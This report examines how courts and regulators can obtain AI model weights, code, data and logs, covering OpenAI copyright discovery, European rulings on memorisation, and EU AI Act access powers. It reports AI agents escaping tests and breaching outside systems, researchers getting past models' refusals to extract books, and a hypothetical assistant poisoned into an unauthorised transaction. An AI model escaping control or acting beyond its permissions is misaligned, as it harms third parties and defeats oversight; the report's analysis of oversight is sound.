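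The evidence also has to be preserved until a court rules on it. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that the duty to keep new logs ended that September, after the sides negotiated narrower terms. A plaintiff who wants to test a model's weights would need a similar order or agreement early, because a provider might not keep every old version.

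Confidentiality alone rarely justifies refusing a discovery request, because a court can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Rule 34 also lets one side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what the other holds, so a court could order a provider to run an expert's tests on its own machines. The secure rooms and enclaves described in the previous section would suit such an order.

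### Code, data and logs in the OpenAI cases

The fullest record comes from the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, explains that a dozen cases by authors and news publishers came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. The companies' main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Authors had also sued OpenAI in California, in *Tremblay*.

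| Date | Material | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ChatGPT's source code | Inspection in a secure room with no internet connection |
| September 2024 | Training data | Inspection in a secure room, on an isolated computer |
| January 2025 | A complete dataset used to train GPT-4 | Production to the authors' lawyers, under a sealed security protocol |
| November 2025, affirmed January 2026 | 20 million chat logs | Production after OpenAI removed identifying details |
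| March 2026 | A further 88 million logs | From before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected text |

A *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) from the authors' cases in New York sets rules for inspecting source code. The code is kept on a computer with no network connection, at the offices of the company or its lawyers. Only outside lawyers and up to three approved experts may inspect it, and they must give five business days' notice and leave their phones outside. They may take notes but may not copy code into them, and they may print at most 50 consecutive pages. The company can watch them from outside the room.

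These terms would be nearly useless for inspecting weights. Fifty pages at 500 numbers a page would hold only 25,000 of a model's billions of weights. The proposed order calls for a computer comparable to those the company uses to work on source code, but a leading model may need dozens of specialised processors just to run. An expert would need time on the provider's own equipment, permission to run tests and a rule about which results they may take out of the room, since activations can reveal weights.

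Plaintiffs have had more success obtaining training data. In *Tremblay*, OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a dataset called English Colang. The plaintiffs objected that this would miss some of the copying, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. It also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

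Training data can settle whether copying took place. The law firm Sterne Kessler (2025) cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which access to the training data let the judge see the copied works and rule on infringement without a trial.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

The news publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had stored. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) described one of its methods as n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that two texts share.

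Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that contain none of the plaintiffs' text can still bear on fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that a broad sample, unlike a filtered one, could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers and books in general.

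OpenAI also argued that full production would invade its users' privacy. Judge Stein considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order sufficient protection. He found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that when one side runs the search, the other can't check whether the results are complete. Auditors have the same problem when a provider runs their tests for them.

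Logs record what a model did for real users, which inspecting its weights can't show. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples. But the logs show the output of the whole product, including its filters, so if a filter blocks a copied paragraph, the log can't show that the model would have produced it.

That may be why the next order matters more for questions about the model itself. In March 2026, Judge Wang told OpenAI to produce the 88 million logs from before its filter, along with parts of its president's journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she said she would explain her reasons later.

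Even after a court orders a company to hand over evidence, the parties may still dispute what the company has. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence and misrepresenting its ability to search its data. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". Few rejected loan applicants could afford litigation like this. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* had by then spent over $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies.

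### Requests that courts refused

Courts have denied discovery requests from both AI companies and the people suing them. In November 2024, Judge Wang refused OpenAI's request for information about the *New York Times*'s own use of AI, seeing no connection to fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI’s discovery motion* (2024). In January 2026, a magistrate judge in the same litigation rejected most of a series of requests for wider discovery from authors and publishers, according to Weld's *Judge Mostly Rejects Discovery Requests In OpenAI MDL* (2026).

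In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued Midjourney and other companies over their image generators. Midjourney had trained on images from LAION, a public collection of links to pictures with captions, and on other sources. The artists requested all the training data. In the *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), the court sided with Midjourney, which had argued that the non-LAION datasets were irrelevant to the artists' claims and too burdensome to produce.

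Disney and other film studios got much more from the same company, Midjourney. In September 2026, a court in Los Angeles approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used for its video model and five generations of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) notes that the copy includes any stored embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the images, but does not mention weights.

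The artists in *Andersen* also wanted to show the companies' most confidential material to their chosen expert, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist who builds tools that disrupt image models. The companies objected, and a magistrate judge barred the artists from sharing it with him. The district judge upheld this in the *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). The same problem could be worse with weights, because few people know how to study them, and many of these experts work for a competitor or do research that a provider could call a threat.

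### The orders that come closest to weights

The artists in *Andersen* proposed a clause on how the companies should produce data about their models. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California told the two sides to discuss how to produce "Model Data, if any" (*Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol*, 2025). The court added that the artists' examples of possible formats didn't oblige the companies to produce anything in those formats.

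The order also settled a dispute over the meaning of "source code". The artists wanted to limit it to human-readable instructions, which would exclude weights. The court chose a broader definition that includes formulas and specifications describing a program's algorithms or structure. Weights probably don't fit this definition either, because it covers descriptions of how software works, and a list of billions of numbers describes very little on its own. A provider could still argue that weights fit and deserve the same protection as source code.

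Only one of the published orders mentions weights by name, and the request came from the AI company, Midjourney, which wanted to know how the studios used AI themselves. In June 2026, the court told the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" any development or training of image or video generators intended for consumers and featuring the works in dispute, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). A party can usually satisfy a "sufficient to show" order with a few documents that establish the facts, so the studios might comply by describing a model without handing over its weights.

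Inspecting a model has sometimes meant only querying it (black-box access). In 2024, the *New York Times* sought to inspect OpenAI's model for evidence of copying. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), OpenAI offered access through an API, capped the number of queries and wanted retail prices for any more.

The OpenAI cases reached an advanced stage without any published order giving someone access to a closed model's weights. By November 2026, both sides had asked Judge Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. A sealed order or a private agreement could still have given someone access to a closed model's weights.

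The plaintiffs had good reasons to focus on other evidence. Training data shows what a company copied, code shows how it processed the copies, and logs show what users received. All three are much easier to explain to a judge than weights. Weights are harder to avoid if a plaintiff claims that the model itself is an unlawful copy.

### Whether weights contain a copy of a work

A company that copies a book to train a model might have to pay for that one act. If the finished weights also contain the book, every copy of the weights is another copy of the book. A court might then stop the company from distributing the model, or order it to destroy the weights.

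In a technology tutorial for Judge Stein, OpenAI said that its models internalise statistical relationships rather than store data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge*. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that the judge in that case at first wanted the artists to explain how Stable Diffusion, an image model, could contain compressed copies of their pictures. He let an amended version of the claim go ahead in August 2024.

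A language model's weights can make one passage of text overwhelmingly likely, even though they don't store it as a string of letters. In the three-token example, "mat" had a probability of 70.5%. If every correct token in a 50-token passage had that probability, the model would produce the whole passage about once in 40 million attempts. At 99.9% per token, it would produce it 95% of the time. The weights hold statistical relationships in both cases, but in the second, anyone can recover the passage by giving the model the opening words.

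Models are too small to store all of their training data. At about 2 bits per weight, the storage rate Li used to estimate model sizes, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 could hold about 17.5 GB. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60,000 GB of text. It could therefore have memorised at most a tiny fraction of that text, though 17.5 GB is still enough for tens of thousands of novels.

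### Getty in London and GEMA in Munich

Two European courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025, and reached opposite results.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing article that Stability had imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, or have contained one at some time, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

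GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the models had memorised the songs and that their weights contained reproductions of them. The court found it irrelevant that the words existed only as probabilities spread across the weights, since a user could make them visible with a prompt. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

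The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. Getty didn't claim that the weights held copies of its photographs, so the English judge didn't have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains it. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced nine texts almost word for word. *Getty* doesn't settle whether an English court would reach the same decision as the Munich court on such evidence.

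The weights played little part as evidence in either case. Most versions of Stable Diffusion are free to download, so Getty didn't need a court order to examine them. The Munich court used only the training data and the outputs to conclude what the secret weights contained.

### Measuring memorised books

Researchers can measure memorisation much more precisely when they have the weights. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50-token passages from throughout each book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens.

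The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage more than half the time, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Such differences complicate lawsuits on behalf of thousands of authors, because a finding about one book is weak evidence about another.

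Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested closed models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They could see only the models' outputs, so they measured how much of a book they could recover in long, nearly exact passages. These are their results for 2025 models on the same Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to get around its refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
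| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The result for Claude is strong evidence that its weights could reproduce nearly the whole book. The result for GPT-4.1 is much harder to interpret. The model eventually refused to continue, so its weights might hold very little of the book or nearly all of it. These percentages can't be compared with the 42% for Llama, which measures the probability of short passages.

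| Access | What it can prove about a book |
|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model can output a passage, but not that it can't |
| Grey-box, with token probabilities | How likely a passage is, even if it never appears in an answer |
| White-box | The same for every passage in the book, without filters, and for each version of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Whether the company used the book in training, and how often users received parts of it |

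An expert with only API access might need thousands of attempts to get the model to produce an unlikely passage even once, and would also have to make sure that the model hadn't found the text through a web search.

An expert can learn how likely the model is to produce each passage without having a copy of the weights. The provider could run the book through the model and return the probability of each token, which would reveal very little about the weights. A plaintiff who asked for these probabilities would have a much stronger case on proportionality than one who asked for the weights themselves, although someone would still have to check that the provider had used the right model.

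### Weights as trade secrets

Closed weights fit the usual definition of a trade secret well. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Weights that a company publishes meet neither condition.

Trade secret status protects weights against theft but doesn't exempt them from discovery. Under Rule 26, a court can excuse a party from revealing a trade secret or restrict how the party reveals it. Courts have mostly ordered restricted disclosure of source code and training data, which providers also call trade secrets.

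The law gives less protection against recovery from outside. Under the US statute, reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) is not an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's trade secrets directive similarly allows people to observe and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a contract forbids it. Providers' terms of service usually forbid it, so a customer who tried to calculate a model's weights could at least be in breach of contract.

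The customer might also have stolen a trade secret, but this is less certain. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a US appeals court held that taking so many with a bot could still be improper. A provider could make the same argument about model weights, since recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 would have taken up to 400 million queries. The researchers who estimated that figure avoided the question by getting OpenAI's permission first.

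## What regulators may demand to see

A regulator with the right powers can order a provider to give it access to a model without suing first, whereas plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that the model's weights matter to their case. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had such a power since August 2026, and its rules explicitly mention weights. American regulators can demand documents from AI companies, but no comparable federal law covers examining the models themselves.

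### How the Commission can reach a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies often build into their products. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. Providers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains.

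The Commission would normally start with documents. Under Article 91, it can ask for the technical documentation the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. Before making a request, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider.

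The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check whether the provider complies with the Act, when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. An investigation of systemic risk doesn't require an earlier request for documents, so the Commission could skip that step in an emergency. In either case the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

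Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold another dialogue, this time about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request stating its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

### What access can include

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision demanding access must specify which components the provider has to open, by what technical means and by when. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The left-hand column below lists the main items the Commission may ask for. The uses on the right follow from the methods described in earlier sections.

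| What the Commission may ask for | Kind of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An API | Black-box, or grey-box if it returns probabilities | Test what the model does |
| The ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is in use | Possibly white-box | Read activations and change them partway through a run |
| Weights | White-box | Fine-tune a copy, search with gradients, record a hash |
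| Source code | Outside-the-box | See how filters and hidden prompts affect the answers |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Outside-the-box | Check which weights the public servers are running |

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, which is far more than most outside evaluators get. The list of what it may request is not exhaustive.

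Training data and logs of users' conversations are not on the list. The Commission could probably still get them, either because some employees can see them or because Article 91 lets it request additional information.

Even generous access could be useless if it is too slow. An evaluator may need to send the same prompt 30,000 times to see a rare dangerous reply, which would take 50 hours if the provider allowed ten queries a minute. The Commission can therefore set minimum speeds, and the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

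The Commission can also require a provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With such logs, a provider could learn which questions the evaluators ask and train the model to do well on them.

But logs also help protect weights from theft, and the regulation leaves open how to reconcile these aims. A log that only the Commission could read might serve both, but it would have to run on the provider's machines.

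Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights, so providers might argue that the Commission went beyond the Act when it added them. That argument looks weak because Article 92 also covers "further appropriate technical means and tools" and requires the Commission to set the detailed arrangements. A provider could still make it in court, and a lawsuit could delay an inspection by months or years.

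### Who may look on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It may choose them from applicants, through a procurement procedure or directly from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them work in universities.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility may be necessary because evaluators who have worked with non-public information about leading models usually did so under contract with the provider.

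Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets or whose independence is in serious doubt. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons, but has no veto. But in the voluntary audits described earlier, the provider chooses which auditors to invite and has sometimes approved what they publish.

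### Fines and other pressure

*Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access, ignoring a request for information or breaking the Act in another way. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

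A company might still pay the fine rather than give access to the model, if it thinks its weights are worth more than 3% of a year's sales. The Commission can search a company's offices in competition cases, but Articles 91 and 92 don't include that power, so it depends on the provider to carry out the order.

The threat of losing European customers may matter more. The Commission can temporarily stop a provider from offering a model in the EU, even before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A refusal to open the model to inspection might count as that evidence, but the Commission would still have to show the risk, perhaps without having seen the model.

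Providers also have some protection. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. A provider can't easily wait for the case to expire, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each new request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total.

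### What the Commission has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how providers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen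 didn't name the recipients, but said some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

It is unclear whether a company can be fined if it does not comply with a first request. Euractiv reports that a company risks a fine for silence only after the Commission has sent a second request. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a refusal as punishable on its own, which fits the wording of Article 101 better. The second request may be the Commission's preference rather than a legal requirement.

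In October, attention turned to AI agents that had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

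The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models. No published report describes such a demand to any other provider, although the Commission may have made one confidentially.

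The Commission can use its powers to request information and access before it opens a formal investigation. An investigation could also end in a fine without anyone examining a model.

### Models that are still in testing

The incidents also raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market or into service.

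Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces these remarks along with the Commission's reply. An unnamed Commission official said it wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

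The Commission's comparison helps explain why it wants to act, but is weaker support for its authority to do so. A law can exempt laboratories from its rules even if a leak would be harmful. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, may still apply.

The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exclusion in Article 2 also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters probably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes.

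*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover models that a company keeps for its own use. It also examines the objections, especially the exemption for scientific research. The Act's preamble suggests that a provider's duties don't apply when it uses a model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company whose model writes most of the code for its public products might have trouble meeting those conditions.

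Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume unreleased models fall outside the Act. This matters for access because OpenAI says a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

The Commission seems to have a fairly strong legal basis for asking OpenAI how it manages risks during development, since OpenAI sells other models in the EU and has duties under the Act. A demand for the weights of a model that OpenAI has never sold would be harder to justify. Article 92 covers evaluations of general-purpose models, but the Act defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the market. A court would have to decide whether an internal model with effects outside the company counts as being on the market.

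### What American governments can see

California's law on leading models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. California's law therefore explicitly covers unreleased models, while the EU has to rely on a disputed reading of its law to cover them.

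But SB 53 gives the state no right to query a model or inspect its weights, so the state sees only what the developer writes. Developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, although they must keep the full versions for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires documents rather than access to models. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports.

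The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements can produce better evidence than a written report, because government staff test the models themselves. But a company can negotiate what the testers see and can decline to renew its agreement.

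President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them and how the models had performed in safety tests. It did not require companies to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Agencies with general powers can still investigate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Such a demand resembles a subpoena, and if a company refuses, the FTC must ask a court to enforce it. The law covers electronic files as well as paper, so the FTC could try to demand weights. A company could object that the demand was irrelevant or too burdensome, much as in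 the lawsuits described in the previous section.

Three federal proposals would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How the government would examine or control models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
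| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. A power to evaluate models doesn't necessarily include a right to the weights, since an agency can run many evaluations through an API. Evaluators inside a company could see much more, including unreleased models, but only if the final law gave them access to the systems as well as the building.

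### Whether weights contain personal data

European data protection law gives regulators another basis for demanding to see a model's weights. If the weights contain personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to them as well as to the training data and the model's answers.

The GDPR treats information as personal if someone could link it to a living person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The assessment has to take account of cost, time and the available technology. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of the following are very unlikely:

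- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

An authority has to test a model to find out whether it will reveal a person's phone number, because the weights look equally meaningless either way. Suppose the training data contained a person's name and ten-digit phone number many times. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 99% after the name, it will produce the whole number about 90% of the time, and an ordinary user could obtain it with one question. If the model has learned nothing about the number and picks each digit at random, the chance is one in ten billion.

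Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights hold only relationships between fragments of text. The European Data Protection Board didn't accept that as a general rule and wanted authorities to judge each model separately. The disagreement resembles the one over whether weights can contain a copy of a song.

The board's test depends on what outsiders can recover, so the result can change even if the weights don't. A model might count as anonymous while it is available only through an API that blocks requests for private details. If the provider published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards and search for names with white-box tools. The board also wants authorities to consider unintended disclosure of a model, which presumably includes theft. A new extraction method could also change the result, even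 for a model that had passed earlier tests.

Data protection authorities can also demand access. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can obtain any information they need for their tasks, and can access personal data and a company's premises and equipment. The maximum fine for refusing access is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than under the AI Act. An authority can investigate a model without first proving that it contains personal data, but the investigation must concern data protection. It couldn't use these powers to find out whether a model is good at hacking, for example.

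A provider can often answer the data protection question without handing over weights. It could prompt the model with names from the training data and report the probability the model assigns to the correct phone numbers or addresses, much as an author might ask for the probabilities of passages in a book. The authority would still have to trust the figures or repeat some of the tests.

### Source code in trade agreements

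Some trade agreements restrict what governments can demand from foreign software companies. Governments agreed to these restrictions largely to stop one another from making companies hand over source code in return for market access.

| Agreement | What it protects | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A regulator or court may require them for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding |
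| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | Source code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure, among others |
| EU and United Kingdom | Source code | Requirements by courts, competition authorities and some regulators concerned with online safety |

The USMCA would probably block a Canadian law that made every American AI company deposit its source code with the government before selling in Canada. It would not stop a Canadian regulator from demanding the code while investigating one company, if the regulator protected it from unauthorised disclosure. Trade rules like these are therefore a bigger obstacle to routine inspection before release than to an investigation after something goes wrong.

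It isn't clear whether the clauses cover weights. Programmers write source code, while training produces weights. Regulation 2026/1755 lists the two separately, which suggests that the Commission considers them different. A provider could reply that weights and architecture together amount to an algorithm, which under the USMCA means a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. But the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and weights are normally stored in separate files.

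A company can rely on such a clause only if its own country is a party to the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, as American companies, can't use the EU's agreement with the United Kingdom to resist the Commission.

The AI Act lets national authorities see the source code of a high-risk system only if access is necessary and tests and documents have proved insufficient. A lender's system for scoring loan applicants generally counts as high-risk. Article 92, which covers the general-purpose model that the lender might have built on, has no such condition. The main duties for high-risk systems like the lender's start to apply in December 2027.

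### Legal power, technical capacity and verification

A government trying to learn what is inside a model can fail for several reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

California is limited mainly by its lack of legal power to test models. Even if it hired expert interpretability researchers, SB 53 would give them only a company's documents to study. If a developer reported that its unreleased model posed little risk, the state could ask for more detail, and its attorney general might use general powers of investigation, but SB 53 would not let anyone require a test of the model.

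The Commission may lack the capacity to use its power fully. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Safety work includes much besides studying weights, and the AI Office supervises many companies. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and can call on the Scientific Panel, but most panel members have other jobs.

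The Commission would also need computers. GPT-5.5 would need about 118 large processors just to hold its weights, if Li's estimate of its size is right. The Commission can avoid that expense by demanding access to the provider's own infrastructure, but it would then depend on the provider to keep the machines running, supply the right model and actually switch off the logs.

Better staff and more computers wouldn't fully solve the last difficulty, checking what the provider says. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, along with researchers and politicians, warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power was used in training and how the model did in safety tests. The fine for giving misleading information deters a provider only if the provider thinks the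 Commission might find out.

The Commission could check some claims about a model without seeing its weights. Suppose a provider reports that its model gave a dangerous answer in 2% of safety tests. The Commission could send 1,000 similar prompts through an API and would expect about 20 dangerous answers, give or take 9. If it got 60, either the report was wrong or the prompts, settings or model differed from those in the provider's tests. The Commission would need the provider's records to find out which.

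A claim about which model the provider runs for the public is harder to check, because the Commission has to connect the inspected weights to the public service. It can demand access to the hosting infrastructure and could ask for the signed hardware reports described earlier. A claim that no other internal model exists is even harder to check, because no test of a disclosed model can reveal an undisclosed one. The Commission would have to look for other evidence, such as computing bills, access logs or reports from employees through its whistleblower tool.

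## Investigating an incident without access to the model

After an AI system causes harm, someone has to work out what it did, why, and who is responsible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this AI forensics. An auditor can choose which inputs to test, but a forensic investigator has to explain one past event, often from records that other people kept for other purposes. The explanation also has to withstand challenges from a court, a regulator or the other side in a contract dispute.

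Investigators may be able to tell what a system did from logs of its actions, but they may need the model itself to find out why. Responsibility depends partly on what people knew and could have prevented, which examining the weights cannot show.

### One incident, three conclusions

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imagined case, mentioned earlier, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can search a store of documents, read customers' histories and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. It steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, then makes a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause could be poisoned training data, hidden instructions, a false document in the store, a change to the model or weak policy checks.

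| Investigator | Main evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering | High |
| The firm | Prompts, documents, logs of tools and policy checks | The suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| An outside regulator | The assistant's outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

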